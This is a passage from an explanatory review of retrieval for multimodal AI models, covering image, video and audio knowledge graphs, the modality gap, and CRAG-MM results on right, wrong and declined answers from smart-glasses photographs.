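| Qwen-VL | 29.0% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4V | 20.5% | 83.0% |

The retrieved label was a proposed answer, so the models mostly had to repeat it. Qwen-VL's score suggests that the label was usually right. VisualGLM received the same labels, because the search did not depend on the model, but it gave the expected name far less often. As with PaLI, many of its errors arose after the search.

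The scoring probably exaggerates the gain, because it required an exact match with the concept's name, which the retrieved label supplied. Without retrieval, GPT-4V described one specimen as "a plant with pink flowers", which is vague but not a hallucination. The list also includes everyday things such as chocolate cake and an electric kettle, so some of the errors without retrieval concerned familiar concepts.

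Zha and colleagues also asked for longer descriptions and used GPT-3.5 to compare those written with and without retrieval. GPT-3.5 chose the version written with retrieval in 82% of cases for VisualGLM but only 56% for GPT-4V. These comparisons do not measure how many false statements either version contained.

In this test, as in Encyclopedic-VQA and the game study, the researchers chose questions or pictures that their own store covered. Retrieval worked well when the search also matched the picture to the right entry. Someone who photographs an arbitrary object can't be sure that the store covers it or that the search will find the right entry.

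### Rare entities

Rare entities are a harder test of that match. *SnapNTell* (Qiu, Madotto and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 7,568 entities and groups a sample of them by how often people view their Wikipedia pages. Its system cuts out the relevant part of a photograph, identifies the entity by finding similar images, and then gathers facts about it from a knowledge graph and the web.

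| Popularity of the entity | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24.4% | 27.1% | 2.7 |
| Middle | 19.1% | 22.7% | 3.6 |
| Low | 6.8% | 12.6% | 5.8 |

Qiu and colleagues emphasize that accuracy on the least popular entities rose by 85% in relative terms. But the system was still only about half as accurate on them as the model without retrieval was on popular ones.

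SnapNTell is the only one of these studies to report a hallucination rate, which fell from 93.2% to 87.4% for the least popular entities. The rate counts every wrong or partly wrong answer, so it equals 100% minus the accuracy. This is a strict measure for a benchmark whose reference answers average about 26 words, because a long answer can easily contain one mistake. The study has no oracle test and does not report retrieval recall, so it cannot show whether the remaining errors came from the search or from the model's use of the results.

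InfoSeek found the opposite for rare entities. On the entities with the fewest page views, PaLI-17B without retrieval did much better than the systems that relied on CLIP to identify the subject, especially on geography questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can sometimes tell where a place is from other clues in the picture, without knowing its name.

The results may conflict because the answering models received different inputs. In SnapNTell, the model received the photograph as well as the retrieved text. On InfoSeek, FiD received only text, so when CLIP misidentified a rare building, FiD could not use the photograph to correct the mistake.

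## What happens when vision-audio models are given knowledge graphs?

Encyclopedias contain a lot of text and pictures but few recordings, so a system that starts from a clip with sound has little to compare it with. VAT-KG, the knowledge graph used in the synthesizer example at the start, links every fact to a short video with its soundtrack. Park and colleagues tested whether VAT-KG and older knowledge graphs improve the answers of vision-audio models.

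### From videos to triplets

They began with 1,162,699 clips, each with a caption or label. A million came from InternVid, a large collection of YouTube videos, and the rest from three smaller datasets called AudioCaps, AVQA and VALOR. They turned the clips into a graph in four stages:

1. They removed clips whose picture, sound and text did not belong together. A sound classifier identified likely voice-overs with background music. CLAP then compared each soundtrack with its caption, and ViCLIP, a similar encoder for video and text, compared the pictures with the caption. This left 124,295 clips.
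2. A language model rewrote each caption with the help of the video's title and description on YouTube, so that "owl" could become "desert tawny owl". The researchers dropped clips without this information, which left 110,786.
3. The language model extracted several possible triplets from each caption, and ViCLIP selected the one that best matched the video.
4. The researchers added descriptions of the two concepts in each triplet, from Wikipedia, Wiktionary or, where neither had an entry, another language model. A word such as "goal" can mean an ambition or a score in soccer, so ViCLIP chose the description that best fitted the clip.

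The finished graph has 110,786 triplets and 102,203 concepts. Human raters judged a sample of 30 triplets more than 95% correct on each of three criteria, so factual errors in the graph are probably not a major problem.

Coverage is a greater concern, because only about 1% of the InternVid clips made it into the graph. One step, which compared each clip's sound with its caption, cut their number from 389,965 to 15,490. CLAP gives a low match score when a soundtrack doesn't fit its caption, but it may also do so when it represents the sound poorly, so this step may have disproportionately removed rare sounds.

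The system retrieves up to five triplets attached to the stored clips closest to the query. The closest clip may still show the wrong thing, so a checker also compares each triplet's wording with the query. Suppose the query is a clip of an electric organ and the closest stored clip shows a pianist. The checker turns the attached triplet into a short sentence, such as "man plays piano", embeds it with the text encoder paired with the video encoder, and measures its similarity to the query clip. If the similarity is below a set threshold, the system discards the triplet. The model that answers the question receives the remaining triplets and the descriptions.

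### Older graphs made little difference

Park and colleagues compared VAT-KG with three older graphs, none of which contains sound. Wikidata5M, a version of Wikidata with about 5 million entities, contains only text. VTKG attaches images to concepts and relations. M²ConceptBase contains images and descriptions, and had greatly helped models name fine-grained concepts shown in images.

In the table, AudioCaps-QA tests models on sound clips, VCGPT on videos, and AVQA and VALOR on videos with sound. A judge model graded the answers, and the scores are out of 100.

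| Benchmark | Model | No retrieval | Wikidata | VTKG | M²ConceptBase | VAT-KG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps-QA | VideoLLaMA2 | 43.13 | 43.58 | 43.02 | 42.19 | 44.60 |
| AudioCaps-QA | Qwen2.5-Omni | 49.00 | 49.78 | 48.95 | 49.78 | 51.30 |
| VCGPT | VideoLLaMA2 | 39.09 | 38.58 | 38.88 | 39.31 | 39.42 |
| VCGPT | Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.21 | 40.82 | 42.96 | 42.78 | 43.50 |
| AVQA | VideoLLaMA2 | 93.19 | 92.70 | 90.52 | 92.92 | 93.28 |
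| AVQA | Qwen2.5-Omni | 93.05 | 92.90 | 92.67 | 92.28 | 93.07 |
| VALOR | VideoLLaMA2 | 25.66 | 26.43 | 25.92 | 25.93 | 28.30 |
| VALOR | Qwen2.5-Omni | 32.42 | 30.28 | 32.70 | 32.31 | 35.44 |

Compared with using no retrieval, the three older graphs lowered the score in 14 of 24 cases. In 21 of the 24, the score changed by less than one point, which is a twentieth of a point on the judge's original scale of 0 to 5. The three larger changes were all decreases. VideoLLaMA2 with VTKG fell from 93.19 to 90.52 on AVQA, and Qwen2.5-Omni with Wikidata lost 1.39 points on VCGPT and 2.14 on VALOR. VAT-KG raised all eight scores, by 0.02 to 3.02 points.

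Most of VAT-KG's gain on VALOR depended on the checker. Without it, VAT-KG raised VideoLLaMA2's score by 0.36 points and Qwen2.5-Omni's by 0.83, compared with 2.64 and 3.02 when the checker was on. On the other benchmarks, the checker changed the scores by less than a point.

Individual clips suggest how badly matched entries do harm. In the synthesizer example, such entries from M²ConceptBase led to an answer about something unrelated. Park and colleagues report that the same graph often failed to help with videos of a discus and of tai chi, and sometimes made the hallucination worse. It also failed to help with videos of an excavator and of hail. In these cases the system searched M²ConceptBase with a picture, and a still image of hail may look much like one of rain, even though the two sound different.

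Commercial models also benefited from VAT-KG, though unevenly. GPT-4o's score on VALOR rose from 46.02 to 55.86, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 67.18 to 69.17. On AudioCaps-QA, both gained less than a point.

### Why video is a poor key to a store of text

Wikidata5M has no clips, so the system had to match the query's embedding directly against text embeddings. *M³KG-RAG*, a later paper by most of the same researchers, argues that such searches return off-topic entries because of the modality gap.

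*Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this gap in CLIP-type encoders. Although these encoders are trained on matching pairs, their embeddings of pictures and texts form two separate clusters. In one example, a text search for "Mountain Fuji" ranks a picture of the mountain below the unrelated sentence "this is a great paper", only because the sentence is also text. *UniversalRAG* (2025) found such clusters for text, images and video in six multimodal encoders, including recent ones designed to narrow the gap.

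To a good approximation, the gap is a constant shift. If v is the embedding of a video, s is where a text would lie without the gap, and c is the shift, the distance between video and text is given by

‖v − (s + c)‖² = ‖v − s‖² + ‖c‖² − 2c · (v − s)

The double bars stand for length. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that the shift is perpendicular to the directions in which meanings vary. If so, the last term is zero, and every squared distance grows by the same amount.

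Suppose two stored texts would lie at distances 1 and 5 from a video if there were no gap, and the gap has length 10. Their actual distances are √(1 + 100) ≈ 10.05 and √(25 + 100) ≈ 11.18, so the better text still comes first. But if the store also contained videos, an unrelated video at distance 8 would rank ahead of both texts. A system that ignores everything beyond distance 6 would find nothing.

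A constant gap therefore disrupts searches of mixed collections but doesn't change the ranking within an all-text collection. Li and colleagues found support for this by replacing a growing share of a text collection with screenshots of the same words. They scored CLIP's ranking of the top ten results from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The score fell from 0.22 with text alone to 0.02 when 99% of the items were screenshots, then rose to 0.36 when all of them were screenshots.

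Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in the Text*, found the same pattern in newer retrievers, some of which use multimodal language models as encoders. The retrievers did well on collections of only text or only images, but much worse on collections that mixed the two. Adding irrelevant text to a collection of images hurt retrieval far more than adding the same number of irrelevant images. All of the queries were text, so the experiments do not directly cover searches that start from a video.

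The modality gap, as a constant shift, explains why a distance limit suited to comparing videos would not work for text, but these results mean it cannot be the whole reason why a text-only graph returns off-topic neighbors for a video. The poor ranking probably has other causes. A sentence made from a triplet is short and general, so "man plays guitar" fits thousands of clips equally well. A clip also shows many things at once, of which the triplet mentions only two. And an encoder can match a video of a tiltrotor with the word "tiltrotor" only if it has learned what the word refers to.

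Comparing video with video avoids this last requirement. An encoder that has never learned the name "tiltrotor" may still place two clips of tiltrotors close together because they look and sound alike, and the name then comes from the stored clip's caption. This could be the main advantage of video-to-video search for unfamiliar concepts, although it only helps if the store has a clip of a tiltrotor.

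Researchers could test how much the shift matters by removing it. Li and colleagues do this by subtracting the average text embedding from each text embedding and the average image embedding from each image embedding, which improved ranking in mixed collections by up to 26 points out of 100. If the same correction made no difference to a video search of a text-only graph, the shift would not be the cause. Park and colleagues do not report such a test.

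### Checking each fact against the clip

In *M³KG-RAG* (December 2025; CVPR 2026), Park, Seo and colleagues tried to improve on VAT-KG. They still searched within the query's own modality, but changed the graph and checked the retrieved facts more carefully.

VAT-KG stores one triplet for each clip. The new graph stores several and joins those that share an entity, so the system can follow facts from one entity to the next. Seven software agents built the graph, all using the same small language model, Qwen3-8B. One agent shortened phrases such as "small brown dog" to terms likely to match Wikipedia entries. Another gave a score from 0 to 10 to each description that the language model had written or adapted, and sent back any that scored below 7. The system discarded descriptions that still scored too low after three rounds.

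As in VAT-KG, the system finds up to five stored clips near the query, follows their links to the triplets, and then adds connected facts. Some of these facts will concern things that are not in the clip, so the system checks whether what each fact describes can be seen or heard.

An object detector looks for both entities in four frames of the video, and the system keeps each entity's highest confidence. A second model estimates how well the triplet, written as a sentence, matches the soundtrack. For a video with sound, the system adds the results:

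presence score = head visible + tail visible + triplet audible

The researchers illustrate this with a clip of a dog eating.

| Retrieved fact | Head visible | Tail visible | Audible | Presence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog eats meat | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 2.27 |
| Dog chews bone | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 1.67 |
| Opossum eats meat | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.91 |

On VALOR, the system discards facts that score below 1.2. It would therefore drop the fact about the opossum but keep the one about the bone, although the detector found little sign of a bone. A fact's score is the sum of its two entities' scores, so a high score for the dog can offset a low score for the bone, and a retained fact may include an entity that isn't present.

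In the last step, Qwen3-8B removes facts that are irrelevant to the question, such as a fact about the floor when the question is which instrument is playing. The model is prompted to keep a fact when in doubt.

Qwen2.5-Omni's scores on VALOR show how much the search and the checks contributed:

| Search | Without checking and pruning | With checking and pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Video and sound matched to text | 36.62 | 36.96 |
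| Video and sound matched to video and sound | 40.91 | 44.67 |

Checking and pruning added 0.34 points after the text search and 3.76 after the same-modality search. They can remove wrong facts but not supply the right ones, so they help little when the search has found nothing relevant.

Even the top left score is 4.2 points above Qwen2.5-Omni's 32.42 without retrieval, and 1.18 above its score with VAT-KG. The new graph therefore did better with a cruder search method than VAT-KG did. This may be because the new graph is richer, but the new system also uses a different prompt.

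In a further breakdown, the object detector alone raised the score from 40.91 to 41.35, and the sound check alone raised it to 41.70. Together they raised it to 42.96, and adding pruning brought it to 44.87 in that set of runs. The checks and pruning also increased the average time per question from 4.3 to 7.0 seconds.

| Benchmark | VideoLLaMA2 with M³KG-RAG | Qwen2.5-Omni with M³KG-RAG | GPT-4o without retrieval | GPT-4o with VAT-KG | GPT-4o with M³KG-RAG |
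|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps-QA | 53.23 | 60.77 | 56.74 | 57.70 | 59.17 |
| VCGPT | 39.92 | 44.35 | 49.68 | 51.49 | 53.05 |
| VALOR | 29.25 | 44.67 | 46.02 | 55.86 | 56.53 |

M³KG-RAG scored highest in every comparison. The two open models gained 10 to 12 points on AudioCaps-QA, and Qwen2.5-Omni gained 12 on VALOR. For GPT-4o, the simpler VAT-KG provided nearly all of the improvement on VALOR, and M³KG-RAG added only 0.67 points.

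### Better answers or fewer false ones?

The judge rewards detail as well as accuracy, so none of these scores is a hallucination rate. In one example from *M³KG-RAG*, Qwen2.5-Omni was asked what kind of environment a recording of ducks came from. It answered "park" without retrieval, and with retrieval it described a natural habitat with ducks, such as a pond, a park or a wetland. The reference answer mentions a wetland or a park with water, so the first answer was short but not false.

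Part of the large gain on AudioCaps-QA may come from fuller answers of this kind. The new prompt encourages longer responses by telling the model to include any matching fact in its answer and add detail from the descriptions. The published scores for no retrieval and for the older graphs are identical to those in the VAT-KG study, so the researchers probably reused them instead of running every system with the new prompt. Giving the models the same prompt with irrelevant facts would have shown how much the wording contributes.

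Retrieval corrected some plain errors. Qwen2.5-Omni mistook a hair dryer on a yellow carpet for a speaker, but named it correctly when given retrieved knowledge. Park and colleagues also show an error made with the cruder search, which matches a video and its sound directly to a text-only store. The search returned facts about five men in a brass quintet, and the model described five musicians. According to the reference, there were four men and a group of women. The example does not include the model's answer without retrieval, so it does not show whether the retrieved facts caused the error.

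The judge can also penalize cautious answers. For a video of a woman playing racquetball, VAT-KG returned facts about both squash and racquetball, and Qwen2.5-Omni described a game similar to squash or racquetball. With M³KG-RAG, it identified the game as racquetball. The judge preferred the second answer for being specific, although the first contained nothing false.

Park and colleagues checked the VAT-KG scores against human opinion. They asked 100 people to rate Qwen2.5-Omni's answers to ten questions from each benchmark:

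| Benchmark | Gain from VAT-KG, model as judge | Gain from VAT-KG, human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps-QA | 2.30 | 7.16 |
| VCGPT | 1.29 | 9.04 |
| AVQA | 0.02 | 10.22 |
| VALOR | 3.02 | 0.45 |

The researchers take this as evidence that the judge's assessments agree with people's. Both favored VAT-KG on every benchmark, but they differed on where it helped. By the judge's assessment, VAT-KG helped most on VALOR, where people saw almost no gain, and made almost no difference on AVQA, where people saw the largest gain. Ten questions are too few to determine which is right.

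They also repeated the model-as-judge evaluation ten times for Qwen2.5-Omni. The average gain on VALOR was 2.94 points, close to the original figure, so random variation between runs does not explain that gain. The average gain fell from the original 2.30 points to 0.91 on AudioCaps-QA, and from 1.29 to 0.18 on VCGPT. M²ConceptBase went from slightly worse than no retrieval on VALOR to slightly better. Differences of under a point in the main comparison are therefore weak evidence for or against any of the graphs. The repeated runs used the same questions, so they do not show whether the gains would hold for new ones.

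### A store made for the test

VAT-KG had an advantage over the older graphs that was unrelated to sound. For AudioCaps-QA, AVQA and VALOR, Park and colleagues used the part of the graph that came from the same dataset's training clips. These did not include the test clips, but they came from the same source and had the same kind of captions.

The source of the retrieved facts matters most on VALOR, where the model describes a whole clip and the judge compares its description with a human caption. Facts from the captions of similar clips may suggest what such a caption usually mentions. Someone who records an unusual instrument at home would not have this help, because they have no matching training set to search.

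VCGPT partly tests whether VAT-KG's other gains came from matching data, because VAT-KG's facts for it came from a different source, InternVid. The gain on VCGPT was small and, in the repeated runs, not clearly distinguishable from zero, as one would expect if matching data explained the other gains. However, the graph in *M³KG-RAG* included training clips from ActivityNet, the source of VCGPT's videos, and the three models still gained only 0.8 to 3.4 points, so VCGPT may simply be less sensitive to retrieval.

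M³KG-RAG's results also depend on its thresholds, which the researchers set separately for each benchmark. In *M³KG-RAG*, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 44.87 on VALOR with a distance limit of 4.5, and between 40.09 and 41.08 with four other limits between 1.5 and 7.5. Those lower scores still beat VAT-KG's 35.44, but by about half as much. Raising the required presence score from 1.2 to 1.8 reduced the result to 34.45, below VAT-KG's, presumably because the system discarded too many useful facts.

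Park and colleagues do not describe a separate set of questions for choosing these settings, so 44.67 may be close to a best case. Anyone reproducing the work will also find two values for the distance limit on AudioCaps-QA, 0.3 in the preprint and 3.0 in the published version.

Neither study breaks down its main results by how rare the concepts are. The VAT-KG researchers did separately score ten hard questions from VALOR, about things such as a tiltrotor. With VAT-KG, Qwen2.5-Omni's score on these rose from 26 to 46, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 58 to 68 and GPT-4o's from 44 to 74. These gains are much larger than those on the full benchmarks, which would be expected if retrieval helps most where a model knows least. But with only ten questions, one answer improving from 0 to 5 points raises the average by 10, so Gemini's entire gain could come from a single question.

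M³KG-RAG may have particular difficulty with rare things because its checks rely on other models. If the object detector cannot recognize a hurdy-gurdy, it will give the instrument a low presence score, and the system may discard a correct fact about it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on these models, and add that their graph may underrepresent rare entities.

### Evidence from other groups

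The two studies share five authors, and no independent group appears to have replicated either system. Other groups have studied retrieval for sound and video, but with different kinds of knowledge.

*OmniRAG-Agent* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) searches the recording itself. The system divides a long video into still frames and pieces of transcribed speech, and the model looks up the parts it needs. This can recover details that a compressed version of the video leaves out, but it adds no outside knowledge. On OmniVideoBench, a test with long recordings, the search raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni from 25.0% to 27.7% and that of Qwen3-Omni from 27.7% to 28.1%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 256 questions, in which case Qwen3-Omni gave only one more correct answer. Accuracy fell in some categories, including reasoning questions, where Qwen2.5-Omni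 dropped from 25.0% to 12.5%, although these categories are small.

*ArtistMus* (2025) reports that retrieval from 3 million Wikipedia passages made answers about music artists substantially more accurate, but the test appears to have used only written questions, with no recordings.

The closest independent evidence on sound comes from Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *AudioRAG*. They wrote or generated 500 questions that require a model to identify something in a recording, such as a musical genre or an animal, and then find a fact about it. In their system, a text model, Qwen3-8B, plans the work, sends questions about the recording to an audio model, and searches the web with Google.

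| Audio model | On its own | With Qwen3-8B and web search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 32.2% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 37.0% | 46.2% |

These figures are accuracies averaged over three runs, so they are easier to interpret than judge scores for descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 45.0% without any help. The system adds both a text model and a search engine, and Lin and colleagues did not test the text model without the search. Some of the gain must come from the planning. For example, when asked how the film mentioned in a recording relates to *Wicked*, Qwen3-Omni correctly identified *The Wizard of Oz* but replied that the recording did not mention *Wicked*. It had misunderstood the question but may well have known the answer.

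An analysis of the errors by GPT-4o supports this reading. Reasoning errors fell the most, followed by errors from missing knowledge. Invalid answers became more common, probably because the system sometimes got stuck in a loop. Mistakes in recognizing the sound fell less because the system still relied on the same audio model. If that model misidentifies a bird's call, a web search will return facts about the wrong bird.

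## Do image and web search make visual assistants more truthful?

Most studies of retrieval for pictures and sound report only accuracy or a judge's score, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately in *CRAG-MM*. They work at Meta, which sells smart glasses with a built-in assistant, and designed the benchmark around questions a wearer might ask about something in view.

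### Photographs from smart glasses

CRAG-MM contains 6,462 single questions and 1,956 conversations about 7,943 photographs. About 79% of the photographs show a scene from the viewpoint of someone wearing the camera, and the subject is often small, off-center or partly hidden. Typical questions are what a sofa costs on Amazon, or whether the dryer in the picture would work in Europe. The researchers sampled entities of high, middle and low popularity to include rare ones, and for part of the benchmark they wrote equal numbers of questions about each group.

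Every system searches the same two stores, and the researchers deliberately added distracting material to both. The image store holds 68,000 pictures of 26,000 entities. For each photograph used to build it, they added up to 30 pictures that look similar but show something else. The web store holds about 800,000 pages. For a question about the Volkswagen Tiguan, it may also contain pages about the Toyota RAV4.

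The image store covers 93% of the entities in the questions, but a search with the full photograph finds the right entity only 52% of the time. Cropping the photograph by hand raises this to 58%. The web search returns a page with the needed fact for an estimated 89% of questions, though this estimate probably holds only if the query names the right entity.

Even when an image search finds the right entity, it may list many wrong ones first. BehnamGhader and colleagues (2026), in *CRAG-MM-Diagnostics*, tested the same image encoder on 1,149 of the harder questions. The first result showed the right entity for 15% of them, and at least one of the first 30 did for 41%.

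Wang and colleagues built a simple system on top of these stores:

1. It searches the image store with the whole photograph, keeps up to 30 results above a similarity threshold, and adds their names and some facts about them to the model's input.
2. If web search is switched on, a small Llama model rewrites the question so that it makes sense without the photograph. "Who wrote this book?" might become "Who wrote *The Martian*?"
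3. The system searches the web store with the new question and adds extracts from the pages it finds.
4. The model answers. Its instructions are to use retrieved material only if it is confident that the material applies, and to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

A wrong identification in the first step can therefore carry over into the web search.

### More answers, and a smaller share of errors

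The table shows the results for single questions. The error shares (wrong answers among those attempted) follow from the published figures.

| Model | Search | Right | Declined | Wrong | Error share | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 36.6% | 38.0% | 25.4% | 41% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Image | 37.9% | 36.8% | 25.3% | 40% | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Image and web | 49.9% | 22.6% | 27.5% | 36% | 22.4 |
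| GPT-5 Mini | None | 37.4% | 43.7% | 19.0% | 34% | 18.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Image | 39.3% | 43.9% | 16.8% | 30% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Image and web | 48.7% | 34.1% | 17.2% | 26% | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | None | 28.2% | 39.1% | 32.8% | 54% | −4.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Image | 13.5% | 71.0% | 15.6% | 54% | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Image and web | 30.1% | 50.1% | 19.8% | 40% | 10.3 |

Wang and colleagues write that adding web search to image search "slightly increases hallucinations for all models". Compared with no retrieval, the full system raised wrong answers only for Gemini. Wrong answers fell slightly for GPT-5 Mini and by 13 points for Llama.

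With retrieval, the share of questions Gemini declined to answer fell by 15.4 points, while right answers rose by 13.3 points and wrong answers by 2.1. Its answers therefore became more reliable on average, even though it gave more wrong ones in total. These are net changes, and the study does not report how many individual answers retrieval corrected or made wrong.

Image search alone affected Llama very differently, halving both its wrong answers and its right ones. The share of its answers that were wrong stayed at 54%, so the model answered fewer questions but got no better at choosing which ones to answer. Its truthfulness score still improved, because a model with more wrong answers than right ones can raise its score by declining questions at random.

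The prompt may have contributed to this reluctance. With image search on, the model received a list of similar-looking things and repeated warnings to ignore any that might not match. Wang and colleagues did not test the warnings without the list, so either could have made Llama more cautious.

Grading errors also affect small changes in these figures. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers report that it was 99.1% accurate against human grades. That figure overstates how well it grades attempted answers, because the published error rates imply that most of the checked answers were abstentions, which are easy to grade. GPT-4o marked about 9% of the right answers as wrong and 8% of the wrong ones as right. At the same error rates in the main test, Gemini's true increase in wrong answers would be about 0.8 points instead of 2.1.

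### When models stopped declining

The researchers tested six more models with the same system. The table compares no retrieval with image and web search together.

| Model | Declined, no search | Declined, both searches | Wrong, no search | Wrong, both searches | Error share, no search | Error share, both searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.9% | 0.9% | 40.2% | 68.4% | 57% | 69% |
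| Pixtral 12B | 36.1% | 4.9% | 42.1% | 53.1% | 66% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 34.4% | 20.8% | 41.3% | 43.9% | 63% | 55% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 54.7% | 34.3% | 26.6% | 27.8% | 60% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 45.9% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 23.6% | 52% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 15.0% | 55.7% | 40.9% | 63% | 48% |

With search, five of the nine models gave more wrong answers and four gave fewer. The rate of declining to answer fell most for those five, by 14 to 31 points. On this benchmark, then, retrieval led to more false statements mainly when it led a model to attempt many more questions.

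The error share fell and the truthfulness score rose for eight of the nine models. The exception, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, declined 28.9% of the questions without search but almost none with it. Its accuracy stayed at about 31%, so its error share rose by about as much as its abstentions fell.

In the conversations, however, which average 4.9 turns, this model's accuracy rose from 38.2% to 55.4% with search. Its wrong answers also rose, from 31.6% to 39.6%, but the share of its attempted answers that were wrong fell from 45% to 42%.

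The conversation scores can mislead because a conversation ends early after two failures in a row, and the remaining turns count as unanswered. This limits how many mistakes a weak model can make. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave wrong answers on 13.4% of turns, but 88% of its conversations ended early. With search, 56% ended early and wrong answers rose to 21.4% of turns, partly because the model reached more turns.

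### Commercial assistants and the competition winner

Wang and colleagues also tested three commercial models in September 2025, with each company's own web search instead of the benchmark's stores. The table also includes the winning entry from a public competition on CRAG-MM.

| System | Right | Declined | Wrong | Error share | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 6.8% | 30.5% | 33% | 32.2 |
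| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.2% | 3.1% | 38.7% | 40% | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.7% | 5.8% | 48.5% | 51% | −2.8 |
| Winning entry | 29.3% | 61.2% | 9.6% | 25% | 19.7 |

The commercial assistants gave wrong answers to between 31% and 49% of the questions. The researchers prompted them to say "I don't know" when unsure, but they attempted at least 93% of the questions. The researchers did not run them without search, so these results do not show whether search made them more or less truthful.

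GPT-5 scored 32.2 for truthfulness, almost the same as GPT-5 Mini's 31.5 with the simple system. GPT-5 gave 14 more right answers per hundred questions, but also about 13 more wrong ones. Whether it is the better assistant depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Suppose a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good. If each wrong answer loses three points, GPT-5 scores −28.8, GPT-5 Mini −2.9 and the winning entry 0.5. The winning entry, the most cautious of the three, would then be the best, but hardly better than a system that never answered.

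The winning entry used the small Llama 3.2 11B as its base. With the simple search system, the same base model got 35.3% of questions right and 43.9% wrong. The winner's accuracy was 6 points lower, but its rate of wrong answers was 34 points lower. Wang and colleagues do not name the winning team in their results, but *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a winning system that combined specialized searches with training to control hallucination.

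These comparisons are approximate because the winner was scored on a private test set, which includes two subject areas absent from the public set used for the other systems in the table. The gap between 9.6% and 30.5% wrong answers is probably too large for the different test sets to explain, but they could explain smaller gaps.

Other competitors did much worse. *EURECOM participation @CRAG-MM 2025 challenge* (2025) reports a truthfulness score of −17.6 for an entry that ranked 43rd on the task with image and web search. The entry would have scored 0 if it had declined every question.

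The commercial assistants and the winning entry all did worse on less popular entities. Wang and colleagues say this is because these entities are harder to recognize and less has been written about them. Poor photographs, especially those with low light or obstructed views, also lowered the commercial assistants' scores, while the winning entry's scores stayed fairly stable.

These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 is also the newest assistant in the later CRAG-MM studies discussed here. Assistants from late 2026 may do considerably better.

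### Finding out what the photograph shows

A system can have the right fact available through web search for 89% of questions and still fail if it cannot identify what to search for. To measure how much this matters, Oh and colleagues took each of their 1,149 questions, recorded the name of the thing in the photograph, and drew a box around that thing. This let them give a model the correct name in place of the photograph, or crop the photograph before searching.

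| What the model received | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and question | 48.9% | 26.2% |
| With image search | 61.5% | 27.2% |
| With text search | 56.7% | 31.0% |
| With both searches | 61.5% | 34.4% |
| With both searches, after automatic cropping | 62.2% | 34.7% |
| Correct name instead of photograph, no search | 59.6% | 34.7% |
| Correct name instead of photograph, with text search | 73.3% | 57.2% |

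Search raised GPT-5's accuracy by up to 13.3 points. The grader counted abstentions as failures, so these figures don't show whether GPT-5 also gave fewer wrong answers.

When Oh and colleagues asked GPT-5 only to name the thing in question, it failed on about 40% of the photographs. But giving it the correct name without any search removed 20.9% of its errors. They conclude that retrieving and reasoning about knowledge is a bigger obstacle than recognition.

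The same results suggest that the two obstacles are closely linked. With text search available, providing the correct name removed about 38% of the errors for both models. A name lets a model use what it already knows and helps the search find the right pages. For Qwen, which has less stored knowledge, the name added 8.5 points without search and 26.2 points with it.

Some of GPT-5's remaining errors resemble the one about Mukden Palace. It mistook the flag of Missouri for the French flag and gave the year France adopted its tricolor, even though the researchers had cropped the picture to the right area before searching. They reviewed 200 failures of this kind. For 41% of GPT-5's, they could not tell whether the cause was a wrong identification or a wrong fact.

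An entity's popularity affected the models' ability to recognize it more than it affected the image search. The rank correlation between an entity's page views and correct identification averaged 0.31 for the models and 0.05 for the search encoders, where 0 means no relationship. This is encouraging for unfamiliar concepts, because a search that works equally well on rare and common things helps most where a model is weakest. But the researchers at Meta built the image store to cover nearly all the entities in the questions, and an ordinary collection would contain fewer pictures of rare ones.

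### Searching with part of the picture

Automatic cropping added less than a point to GPT-5's accuracy but made a much larger difference for a system that learned to choose what to search for. In *PixSearch*, Kim, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model to decide, while writing its answer, whether to search with text, the whole photograph or one region of it. When asked about a car in a busy street, the model outlines the car and searches with that part of the picture. Several of the researchers also worked on CRAG-MM.

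| Search | Right | Declined | Wrong | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 20.0% | 60.2% | 75% |
| Question as text | 18.2% | 19.1% | 62.7% | 78% |
| Whole photograph | 31.2% | 18.1% | 50.5% | 62% |
| Chosen by the model | 36.9% | 21.6% | 40.7% | 52% |

This is the clearest case on CRAG-MM of search replacing wrong answers with right ones. The model declined to answer about as often as before, while wrong answers fell by 19.5 points and right ones rose by 17.3. When the model could search only with regions, it answered 42.3% of the questions wrongly, so regions account for nearly all of the benefit.

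Text search did not help here because it used the original question as its query. A search for the conservation status of "this animal" can return the right species only by luck. A similar text search did help GPT-5 in Oh and colleagues' tests, perhaps because some questions name a second thing to search for. For example, searching for how a white car compares with the Hyundai Ioniq 5 will at least return pages about the Ioniq.

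Searching with a chosen region instead of the whole photograph helped most with photographs from smart glasses, where wrong answers fell from 54.3% to 44.7%. On ordinary photographs, where the subject usually fills more of the frame, wrong answers fell from 39.7% to 35.4%.

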